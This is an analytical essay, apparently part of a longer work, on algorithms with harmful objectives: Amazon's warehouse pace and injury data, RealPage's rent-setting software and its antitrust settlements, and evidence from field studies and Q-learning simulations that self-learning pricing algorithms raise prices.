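Amazon says the trial showed that "the intervention was ineffective". A company witness said, more narrowly, that the software could not enforce the limit. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether picking fewer items protects workers' backs. Amazon could also have lowered the rates it expected of pickers without new software. Instead, it kept the hourly breaks, although they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal disorders, according to an internal document.

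### Amazon's reply

Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, the two would have risen together. Between 2019 and 2023, its deliveries became faster, but recorded injuries per worker fell by 28% and injuries that kept people off work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and removing steps, not to "pushing people harder". This is a good answer to the claim that fast delivery itself causes injuries. But if Amazon's explanation is right, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people pick, which is what Soteria and Elderwand studied.

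Amazon's second argument is that Soteria's methods were flawed. In 2022, just after Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf reached a workstation, Amazon asked Core AI, an internal group of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the team's work. Core AI found no statistically significant evidence that speed caused injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

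Differences between workers are a problem for Core AI as well as Soteria. In a hypothetical example, Ann picks 100 items an hour and has a 4% chance of injury in a year, while Ben picks 250 and has a 2% chance. If each picked 50 more an hour, Ann's risk would rise to 5% and Ben's to 3%. Comparing Ann with Ben makes speed look safe, even though working faster would increase the risk of injury for both.

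Researchers can see the effect of speed only by tracking what happens when the same person's pace changes, and Core AI's data did not let it follow workers over time. Its report acknowledges this, and also says that some people may have slowed down because they were already hurt and that it had no data on the rates Amazon expected. High expected rates might make people rush and get injured.

Core AI nevertheless recommended cancelling the trial of pauses between shelves, and Amazon cancelled it. The trial could have provided much better evidence than either team's analysis, especially if Amazon had randomly chosen which workstations got the pauses.

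A third internal study, by another team in 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses but little or none in several other kinds of building. An Amazon witness also criticized this study for leaving out factors such as how long people had worked there.

Amazon also says it never used Soteria, but it changed to a 3% threshold about two months after the team's recommendation, which suggests that it did. The flaws that Core AI found in 2022 cannot explain why managers rejected the proposals in 2020, when the recorded reason was productivity.

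### The Washington State case

The strongest outside support for the claim that Amazon's pace of work is dangerous comes from Washington State. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on Trial* lists four citations that the state's Department of Labor & Industries issued between May 2021 and March 2022 over warehouses in DuPont and Kent and the delivery station in Sumner. The department alleged that the pace of work put people at risk, and in one citation that Amazon had done so willfully.

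Amazon appealed, and in July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out the citations, ruling that the department had not established that the pace was hazardous, according to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024). The judge had heard criticism of Soteria as well as testimony from workers and ergonomists. The ruling does not show that the pace was safe, but the judge heard weeks of testimony from both sides, while the Senate staff worked with very few internal documents.

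Amazon adds that the decision was "upheld on appeal". The Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, the state agency for which Pfeifer had heard the case, upheld it in October 2024, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). The department planned to take the case to a superior court, which could consider it again.

In December 2024 the U.S. Department of Labor announced a settlement with Amazon that ended its ergonomics cases over ten of the company's sites before trial. Amazon must assess ergonomic risks across its facilities, update the assessments every year, and investigate and introduce ways to reduce the risks. The company can decide whether to include a slower pace of work among them.

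### What the injury rates show

US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. The table gives the number of these injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's warehouses and the national average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees.

| Year | Amazon | Large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
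| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, each measure the change in Amazon's injury rate from a year that suits their case. Amazon starts from 2019, its worst year in the data. The Strategic Organizing Center starts from 2020, a pandemic year, and finds an improvement of less than 2% by 2023 (Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury*). Measured from 2017, when the rate was about 7.3, the decline was roughly 10%.

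Amazon reports that its US warehouse injury rate in 2025 was 39% lower than in 2019 and 16% lower than in 2024. Applied to the 2019 rate in the table, those percentages give about 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2024, the same as in 2023, and about 5.5 in 2025. The lack of progress in 2024 fits the finding in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that 38% of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the rate rose that year. The drop in 2025 is substantial, but Amazon's US warehouses still missed the goal it set in 2021 of halving its injury rate by 2025, whether the baseline is 2019 or 2020.

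The choice of comparison group matters even more. Amazon compares itself with large warehouses because its own have 1,400 employees on average, but a few very large ones pull up that average, and most have fewer than 1,000. The bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of all large-warehouse workers, so it is mostly comparing itself with itself. If Amazon had 6 injuries per 100 workers and its rivals had 3, the average would be 5.4. Amazon's rate would be only 11% above the average, but twice its rivals' rate.

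The Senate HELP Committee excluded Amazon from the average for warehouses of all sizes and found that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. This is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that speed explains the gap, because Amazon's rivals may handle different goods or record injuries less carefully. In courier and express delivery, a separate category, Amazon had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

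The injury rate is itself a proxy, and the company can influence it. The Senate staff allege that Amazon's on-site first aid centres keep some injuries out of the records by delaying sending people to doctors. Amazon denies this and says that a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. An employer can also reduce the number of injuries that keep people off work, without preventing any injuries, by moving injured workers to lighter duties. The Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 injuries per 100 workers at Amazon led to a job transfer or similar change, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon called the reporting categories "subjective" and said that competitors report under different codes.

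Robots may help explain why serious injuries fell faster than total injuries. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Severe injuries were about 40% less common at robotic warehouses, but minor ones were about 77% more common. If a conventional warehouse had three severe and three minor injuries per 100 workers, a robotic one would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 minor, so the total would rise from 6 to 7.1. Robots bring shelves to pickers, who avoid long walks but can repeat the same movement far more often while standing in one place.

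### An omission that managers knew about

Amazon's work rates did not account for physical strain. Before 2020, this looked like an ordinary oversight, because the company had never thoroughly analyzed what caused its injuries. After Soteria's first reports, managers at least had good reason to suspect that discipline for slow work was hurting people.

The objective was still misspecified if Amazon meant its promise to become "Earth's Safest Place to Work", because a ranking by speed does not serve that goal. But managers rejected changes that might have reduced injuries, because the changes could lower productivity. They then had the same researchers calculate how fast people could work at a given level of injuries. This looks deliberate, which would mean that the objective matched what Amazon wanted.

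Amazon's best defence is that it faced no such choice, because its economists found that speed did not cause the injuries. If managers believed that finding and it was wrong, they made a forecasting error. That could excuse the 2022 decision to cancel the pauses, but not the 2020 decisions.

Amazon clearly does want fewer injuries, and says it has invested more than $2.5 billion in safety since 2019. Some of its software now directs workers to store and pick goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon says this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If Elderwand's limit rose in proportion, it would be about 2,040 items a shift, still well below the average picker's 2,398. The software does show that an optimizer can take strain into account, at least where this does not slow the work down.

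The law gave Amazon little financial reason to go further. Over two years, federal regulators proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations, an average of under $6,000 each. Injuries also cost the company money through compensation claims and staff turnover, but workers bear the pain and much of the lost income.

### Limits on monitoring and quotas

In December 2023, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million under privacy law over the data its scanners collected. CNIL objected to measures of idle time and to an indicator that flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. France's highest administrative court later cut the fine to €15 million. The 1.25-second indicator was meant to catch errors, but it shows that scanners can detect haste as easily as slowness. A company could use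 the same data to protect workers from going too fast, so a ban on collecting it might prevent intrusive monitoring but also remove a useful safeguard.

By the end of 2024, four American states had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and what happens if they miss them. A proposed federal law would also ban quotas that prevent people from following safety rules or using the toilet. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024, and the company responded that it had no fixed quotas. Write-ups based on rank make this argument possible, because workers can't know in advance what speed will keep them out of the slowest 5%. Unless a disclosure law covers the ranking rule itself, an employer can comply without telling workers anything useful.

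Washington State issued the first citations under its warehouse quota law in April 2025, against a Safeway distribution centre that often tracked toilet and meal breaks to the minute. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) puts the fines at just over $26,000. Fines show that states enforce these laws, but not whether the laws reduce injuries. Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers could test this by comparing changes in injury rates between states with and without them, if they accounted for the nationwide decline in injury rates at Amazon.

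In October 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked New York's labor department to investigate Amazon (Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026)). Union members at one warehouse in the state have since won a state investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

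## Rent-setting software and RealPage

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that landlords use it for about 4.2 million American apartments, roughly a tenth of all rented homes. Since 2022, renters and government lawyers have accused RealPage of helping competing landlords raise rents together. If they are right, the software may have served landlords well at their tenants' expense.

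### How the software set rents

RealPage had two closely related products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. In 2017 it bought Lease Rent Options (LRO) from its main competitor but continued to run LRO separately.

YieldStar and AI Revenue Management used the records landlords keep in their property management software, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Every day, one large manager, Willow Bridge, sent RealPage such data and reviewed its recommended rents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its settlement with the company. LRO used figures that landlords typed in, which sometimes included rivals' private data.

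The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three models in RealPage's AI Revenue Management software. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. The other two predict how likely current tenants are to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal rent and one after. The software combines these predictions with other data to estimate supply and demand in the building. It also sets a target for how many apartments of each type the landlord should have leased by a given date, and a lower target supports a higher rent because the landlord needs fewer tenants.

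According to RealPage's FAQ, quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, the software gives priority to a building's own data when determining whether a rent should rise or fall. It then uses pooled data from many landlords to estimate how strongly tenants would react, and so how large the change should be.

That estimate determines how the software trades occupancy against rent. Suppose a building has 100 apartments.

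| Monthly rent | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 97 | $145,500 |
| $1,600 | 93 | $148,800 |
| $1,700 | 86 | $146,200 |

A manager who follows the industry's traditional rule of keeping the building full would charge $1,500, while software that maximizes income would charge $1,600 and leave four more apartments empty. The higher rent doesn't require coordination, since a landlord would make the same choice even if no rivals used the software.

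Other features relied more directly on rivals' data. The Justice Department alleges that the software used competitors' private information to calculate a floor and a ceiling for rent, and that recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,700, and the model calculates $1,320 in a weak month and $1,760 in a strong one. The landlord sees $1,400 and $1,760, so the average recommendation rises from $1,540 to $1,580. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy.

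### Own profit and joint profit

The most important question about the software is whose profit it maximized. Suppose two landlords have no costs, and each rents out 100 − 2p + r apartments, where p is its own rent and r is its rival's. A landlord that maximizes its own income, p(100 − 2p + r), charges (100 + r)/4. If both do this, each charges 33.3.

Now suppose that software sets each rent to maximize the landlord's own income plus a share τ of the rival's. For the first landlord, it maximizes

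p₁q₁ + τ·p₂q₂,

where q is the number of apartments let. Both landlords then charge 100/(3 − τ).

| Weight on the rival's income (τ) | Rent | Apartments let by each | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own profit) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 1 (joint profit) | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

When the objective is joint profit, each landlord earns 12.5% more. Rents are 50% higher, and a quarter of the tenants go without an apartment in either building.

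Software could also set the joint rent by mistake. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possible causes, including a poor estimate of how tenants respond to rent. Suppose the software raises both rents from 33.3 to 40 at the same time. Each building loses 6.7 tenants, whereas a landlord who raised its rent alone would lose 13.3. A program that ignores the rival's increase will estimate that each extra dollar loses one tenant instead of two. It will then model demand as 100 − p and maximize the landlord's own profit, p(100 − p), by setting the rent at 50, which is the joint rent.

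### Getting landlords to accept

Jointly set rents are hard to sustain because each landlord can gain by undercutting the others. If two landlords both charge 50, one can earn the most by cutting its rent to 37.5 while its rival stays at 50. Its income rises from 2,500 to 2,813, and the rival's falls to 1,875. High rents therefore last only if most landlords follow the recommendations.

RealPage made it easy for landlords to follow its recommended rents. Managers could accept or review the rates on screen, or use a setting that accepted them automatically. President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers cites allegations that RealPage pushed landlords to turn this setting on. To reject a recommendation from RealPage's AI Revenue Management software, a manager allegedly had to give a business reason for each type of apartment.

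Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommendations. If the software was recommending joint rents, that acceptance rate would have kept most landlords from undercutting each other. It does not prove that RealPage pressured managers, since they would also accept good advice, and RealPage says they were free to change or ignore the recommendations.

### Evidence from rents and vacancies

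Calder-Wang and Kim studied apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end, their data covered about 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which pricing software and when they started. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software, including buildings run by each of the 20 largest managers.

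They first compared buildings with and without the software in the same metropolitan area and price range. Buildings with the software charged less and had fewer vacancies during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged more and had more vacancies during the recovery. The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond faster to the market, because coordination would have kept rents up. The recovery result is less informative, since faster responses and coordination would both raise rents when demand is strong.

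Differences between neighbourhoods are more revealing. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If strong demand alone had raised the rents, vacancies should have fallen. Nearby buildings using a competing program had no clear effect. However, higher costs in some neighbourhoods could also have raised both rents and vacancies.

Because nobody outside the company can see a building's true cost, the researchers built a model of renters' choices in ten cities and used it to test whether owners were maximizing their own profit or joint profit. Suppose a building charges $1,400. The model might imply that its owner adds $400 to costs when maximizing its own profit, but $450 when maximizing joint profit, so the building's cost would be $1,000 or $950. The true cost should not depend on how many similar buildings stand nearby, so the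 researchers checked which objective implied costs that came closer to meeting this condition.

For 2009 to 2017, a model in which landlords maximize joint profit fitted the data better than a model of competition, both among RealPage's users and among LRO's users. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, and values above 1.96 are unlikely to be due to chance. The test showed no clear sign of coordination between the two groups. This makes collusion by other means a less likely explanation, because landlords colluding that way would have had little reason to divide themselves by software. After RealPage bought LRO, the test did not clearly distinguish competition from full coordination across the merged company's users, which is consistent with RealPage's account that it ran the products separately.

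In 2019, the joint markup exceeded the separate markup by an average of $24.90 a month per apartment, or about 1.7% of the average rent in the ten cities. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives an annual figure of $1.5 billion, which is higher than its monthly figure implies. If users coordinated across all of RealPage's products, the difference would be $53.10 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim used this larger figure in slides they presented six days after the date on the paper, although their test found no clear evidence of full coordination across the products.

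The test compares two simplified models of the market, so both could be wrong. The data also end before AI Revenue Management was available, and the researchers could not inspect any of the software. They say their results cannot establish how the higher prices arose or whether anyone broke the law.

### Why the White House estimate was $70

In 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that tenants in buildings using RealPage's products paid an extra $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, because of coordination, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council took its evidence of coordination from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study and did not run its own test.

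Rents were higher in 2023 than in 2019, but most of the gap between $70 and $25 seems to come from a different assumption about where tenants go. When a landlord raises the rent, some of the tenants who leave move to another building that uses the same product. The more of them do so, the more the landlords gain by raising rents together. With the method in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, the extra rent works out as

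p × R / [(1 − R)(e − 1)],

where p is the rent, R is the share of departing tenants who move to a building with the same product, and e is the percentage of tenants a building loses if it alone raises its rent by 1%. The table applies this formula to both studies.

| | White House | Calder-Wang and Kim, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Rent (p) | $1,750 | $1,431 |
| Tenants lost per 1% increase (e) | 4.79% | 3.26% |
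| Share who move to the same product (R) | 13% | 3.4% |
| Extra rent per month | $70 | $22 |

The Council inferred tenants' moves from how widely landlords used each product. It knew how sensitive tenants were to a rent increase at one building and to an increase at all apartments, and interpolated linearly between the two. For a product used in 22% of a city's apartments, this gives an R of 13%.

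Calder-Wang and Kim instead estimated how renters choose among individual buildings. In their model, 79% of renters who leave a building move to housing outside the data, such as smaller rental buildings, and 21% move to another building in the data. About a third of the apartments in the data used pricing software, divided between two main products. R is therefore about 3.4%, which gives $22, close to the paper's $25. At the White House's rent of $1,750, the result would still be only $27.

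The lower estimate is more convincing because it uses data on individual buildings. The Council describes its figures as approximations based on limited data. Both estimates leave out landlords without the software, who may raise rents when their neighbours do, so both methods probably understate the full cost of coordination, if it happened.

### Objections to the evidence

Sharing data can change rents even if every landlord maximizes only its own profit. Suppose the 100 in the demand formula becomes 80 in a weak year and 120 in a strong one. Landlords who cannot tell which year it is charge 33.3 in both. With better data, they charge 26.7 in the weak year and 40 in the strong one. The average rent is unchanged, but tenants in the strong year pay 20% more. Landlords earn about 4% more overall.

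*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The preliminary draft proposes a method to separate rents that better information could explain from rents so high that landlords could sustain them only by punishing anyone who undercut them. Both researchers who wrote the earlier study also worked on this one, so they evidently do not consider their joint-profit test conclusive.

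Another objection is that nearly full buildings have little to gain from coordinating. A landlord with no empty apartments has no reason to cut its rent, because it could not house the tenants a lower rent would attract.

| Apartments in each building | Separate rent | Joint rent | Landlords' gain from coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 33.3 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 4.2% |
| 55 | 45 | 50 | 1.0% |
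| 50 | 50 | 50 | None |

This is a serious objection to claims of very large effects, since occupancy in the ten cities averaged 94.8%, but a weaker one to an estimate of $25. Calder-Wang and Kim's model already allows a landlord's costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. Landlords can also coordinate by leaving apartments empty. With 55 apartments each, the two landlords would leave five empty to charge the joint rent. The study found more vacancies where more neighbours used the same program.

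RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents, and that its data have historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, called the company "part of the solution to addressing the cost of housing".

The study supports part of this defence, because RealPage's users cut rents faster in the recession. But they also raised rents faster in the recovery, and a floor under recommended rents, if it worked as the Justice Department alleges, would have limited any cuts. A company that sells pricing software also has a reason to recommend competitive rents, since landlords could lose tenants by charging too much, but that reason weakens as more of their rivals adopt the same software.

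### The Justice Department settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords the following January. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared private data and agreed to use software that aligned their rents. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would change the software.

| Part of the software | Main new limit |
|---|---|
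| Calculating a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local patterns | Current models may use data by state or region, and new ones only nationwide |
| Floor and ceiling | Rents must be able to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Target number of leases | No artificial reductions |
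| Acceptance | No requirement or reward for accepting, and landlords choose their own automatic settings |

RealPage must also stop collecting private data through surveys and avoid discussions of pricing strategy at its meetings with landlords. A monitor will check its compliance for at least three years. The settlement would last seven years, although the department could end it after four.

RealPage agreed to follow these terms while it waited for a judge to approve them. Approval still appeared to be pending in July 2026. That month, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge allowed the company to use RealPage's products without extra certification once the court had entered the RealPage judgment. The judge had already approved a settlement with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar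 Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026).

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the settlement would "bless the legality" of the company's past and planned changes to its products, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. But the settlement mostly restricts data and features, and may not prevent the forecasting mistake described above. If many landlords raise rents at once, each building's records will show few tenants leaving. Software trained on those records, even without rivals' private data, could still underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising rents alone.

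### Renters' lawsuits and state laws

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements with renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. The official settlement website, the Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000. The fund covers people who rented apartments in properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing products between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

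The fund comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments. It covers a period of just over seven years, but $86 is less than four months of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimated $25 a month. Many apartments will have had several tenants in that time, so the average tenant's share would be smaller.

RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states that joined the Justice Department's lawsuit with no remaining claims, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). One landlord, LivCor, has settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Washington, DC, has settled with several landlords in a separate case, including two for a combined $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).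 The judge in that case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

New York and California have also passed laws on shared pricing software. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from two or more owners and recommends prices. It applies to public as well as private data, so it goes further than the federal settlement.

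California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. The law would not easily apply to pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without sharing software or data.

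### Whether the software failed its owners

Landlords showed few signs of disappointment with the software. They accepted most of its recommendations, and RealPage told investors that its users' renewal rate was about 96.5% in 2019. Even if landlords themselves paid renters the whole $360 million, that would be small compared with seven years of the extra income that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate.

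A landlord could still complain that the software did not maximize the landlord's individual profit. In the example, a landlord advised to charge 50 could earn 12.5% more by charging 37.5 if its rival stayed at 50. But the rival would soon respond, and both would end up earning less than if they had followed the recommendations. Landlords as a group therefore had good reason to be content with software that maximized their joint profit.

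If RealPage deliberately chose that objective, the software worked as designed but lacked a constraint reflecting the legal requirement that competitors set their prices independently. If the software underestimated how many tenants a single landlord would lose at higher rents, the objective was lawful but the forecast was wrong. Zillow's forecasting errors cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and it closed its home-buying business within months. A forecasting error that raised landlords' profits could last for years because no landlord would have had a reason to report it.

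The settlement gives the Justice Department access to RealPage's code and to documents on how the company trains its models. With that access, investigators could find out which explanation is right by checking whose profit the software maximizes, and whether it estimates tenants' reactions from rent changes one landlord made alone or from changes many landlords made together.

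## Self-learning pricing algorithms

A self-learning pricing algorithm tries out prices, records the profit from each, and shifts towards the ones that earned more. It doesn't need fixed rules chosen by sellers, which Amazon's repricers followed, or a common supplier like RealPage, which advised competing landlords with the same software. Two such algorithms may end up charging nearly as much as a single owner of both businesses would, even when each is set to maximize its own seller's profit.

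### German gas stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where gas stations must report every price change to a government unit within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how stations' margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel) changed after machine-learning pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

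No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. Their 2021 version covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. For each station, they measured how often prices changed, how large the changes were and how quickly the station reacted to a rival, and found the week in which each measure shifted most sharply. If at least two of the three shifted within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. They found 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the shifts came in the spring and summer of 2017. On average, stations with a shift in the number of price changes went from 6 a day to 9, and those with a shift in reaction time went from 64 minutes to 54.

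The final version uses four measures, including how strongly prices respond to crude oil prices and local weather, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023). About 20% of stations count as adopters under that method too.

A well-managed station might buy the software and also raise its margin for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office that helps its stations buy software presumably doesn't do so because of conditions at any one station.

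In the 2021 version, adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. Margins rose by 0.3 cents at stations with no rival in their postal code, which could be chance, and by 0.9 cents at stations with rivals. That difference is within the margin of error, so postal codes with exactly two stations are more informative. Margins there did not change detectably when only one station adopted, but when both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, and the pump price rose by 4 cents.

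Most of the increase came late.

| Time since both stations adopted | Increase in margin per litre |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 cents |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 cents |
| More than a year | 3.9 cents |

Only the last figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The estimates also changed from version to version. For postal codes with two stations that both adopted, Assad's August 2020 draft gives an increase of 28%. For the final version, which adds postal codes with three stations, Clark and Ershov give almost 40%, but the marketing research institute MSI (2024), summarizing a talk Ershov gave that year, gives 30%. This variation isn't surprising, because in the 2021 version's data both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postal codes. That version's estimate is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 66%. In every version, margins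 in these small markets rose only where every station adopted.

After both stations adopted pricing algorithms, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not follow increases any faster. Before adoption, the more expensive station undercut its neighbour on about three days a month, and afterwards this practically stopped. A station, like shop A in the Amazon example, gains little from a price cut that its rival copies within minutes.

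### What the German data leave open

It is still unclear which programs the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since that summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, had contracts with two German brands.

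The explanation depends partly on which programs the stations bought. If both stations in a pair bought the same one, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, as RealPage allegedly did for landlords. If they bought different ones, the algorithms may have learned on their own to avoid price cuts. A brand's head office might also have given its stations a new, faster pricing rule that involved no learning. That would produce the same sudden shifts in behaviour, and using adoption by the brand's other stations to predict a station's own adoption would not rule it out.

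The year-long delay is the best evidence for learning, since a fixed rule that matched every cut should have raised margins sooner. The German results are also evidence against Brown and MacKay's model of fast repricing, described earlier, which predicts higher prices even when only one of two rivals has the faster software. Prices in Germany did not rise in that case.

### How Q-learning sets prices

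Simulations let researchers examine the algorithm as well as its prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. A situation, s, consists of the prices that all sellers charged in recent rounds. Each cell, Q(s, a), contains an estimate of the total future profit from charging price a in situation s, with later profit counting for less.

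In each round the program usually charges the price with the highest estimate for the current situation. Occasionally it picks a price at random, because it can learn about a price only by charging it. It then sees its profit, π, and the new situation, s′, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest result. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's. The last term is the highest estimate in the new situation.

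The two landlords in the RealPage section can show how such a program might learn to keep its price high. Each earns 2,222 when they compete and 2,500 when both charge the joint rent of 50, but one can earn 2,813 for a single round by cutting its rent to 37.5. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.95, so that earning 2,500 in every round is worth 50,000. Suppose the program's table values a cut at 50,500, but the other landlord's program has learned to answer cuts with several rounds of low rent, which makes the situation after a cut worth only 48,000. When the program tries the cut, its estimate becomes

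0.9 × 50,500 + 0.1 × (2,813 + 0.95 × 48,000) ≈ 50,291.

After two more tries, the estimate is 49,934. That is less than 50,000, so from then on the program charges 50 except when it experiments.

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market and ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters, running each session until the programs' behaviour settled. Each unit cost the seller 1. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge 1.93. The programs were given no information about demand and could communicate only through their prices. Their prices usually settled somewhat below 1.93 but well above 1.47. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

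When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Even a short punishment can make a price cut unprofitable. In the landlord example, a cut gains 313 once, and each later round at the competitive rent costs 278, so two such rounds outweigh the gain.

### Measuring the rise in profit

Economists often report the results of these experiments as an index:

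(observed profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner would. If the landlords each earn 2,450, the index is (2,450 − 2,222)/(2,500 − 2,222) = 228/278, or 0.82.

| Rent both charge | Profit of each | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 2,222 | 0 |
| 42.9 | 2,450 | 0.82 |
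| 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 57.1 | 2,450 | 0.82 |
| 66.7 | 2,222 | 0 |

When the index is 0.82, the rent is 42.9, which is 58% of the way from the competitive rent to the joint rent. The index is higher than 58% because profit changes little near its maximum. Above the joint rent, the index is a bad proxy for harm to tenants because it falls as rents rise, returning to 0 at 66.7, twice the competitive rent.

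### Training time, identical programs and poor learning

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A gas station that set a new price every minute would complete 500,000 rounds in just under a year, but a shop that changed its prices once a day would need almost 1,400 years. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning can learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a firm. One reply is that the programs began raising prices long before they finished learning. A company could also train its program in a simulated market first, but the simulation would have to predict how rivals behave.

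*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues found similar results when sellers had different costs or demand, but both sellers were still Q-learners. Other learning methods can lead to much lower prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), seven standard learning algorithms played each other and themselves in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after 10 million rounds. When UCB played itself, prices stayed near the maximum. These results show that the learning method affects prices, but not that Q-learning would fail to keep them high in Calvano's market, where competition is less harsh because a more expensive seller keeps some customers.

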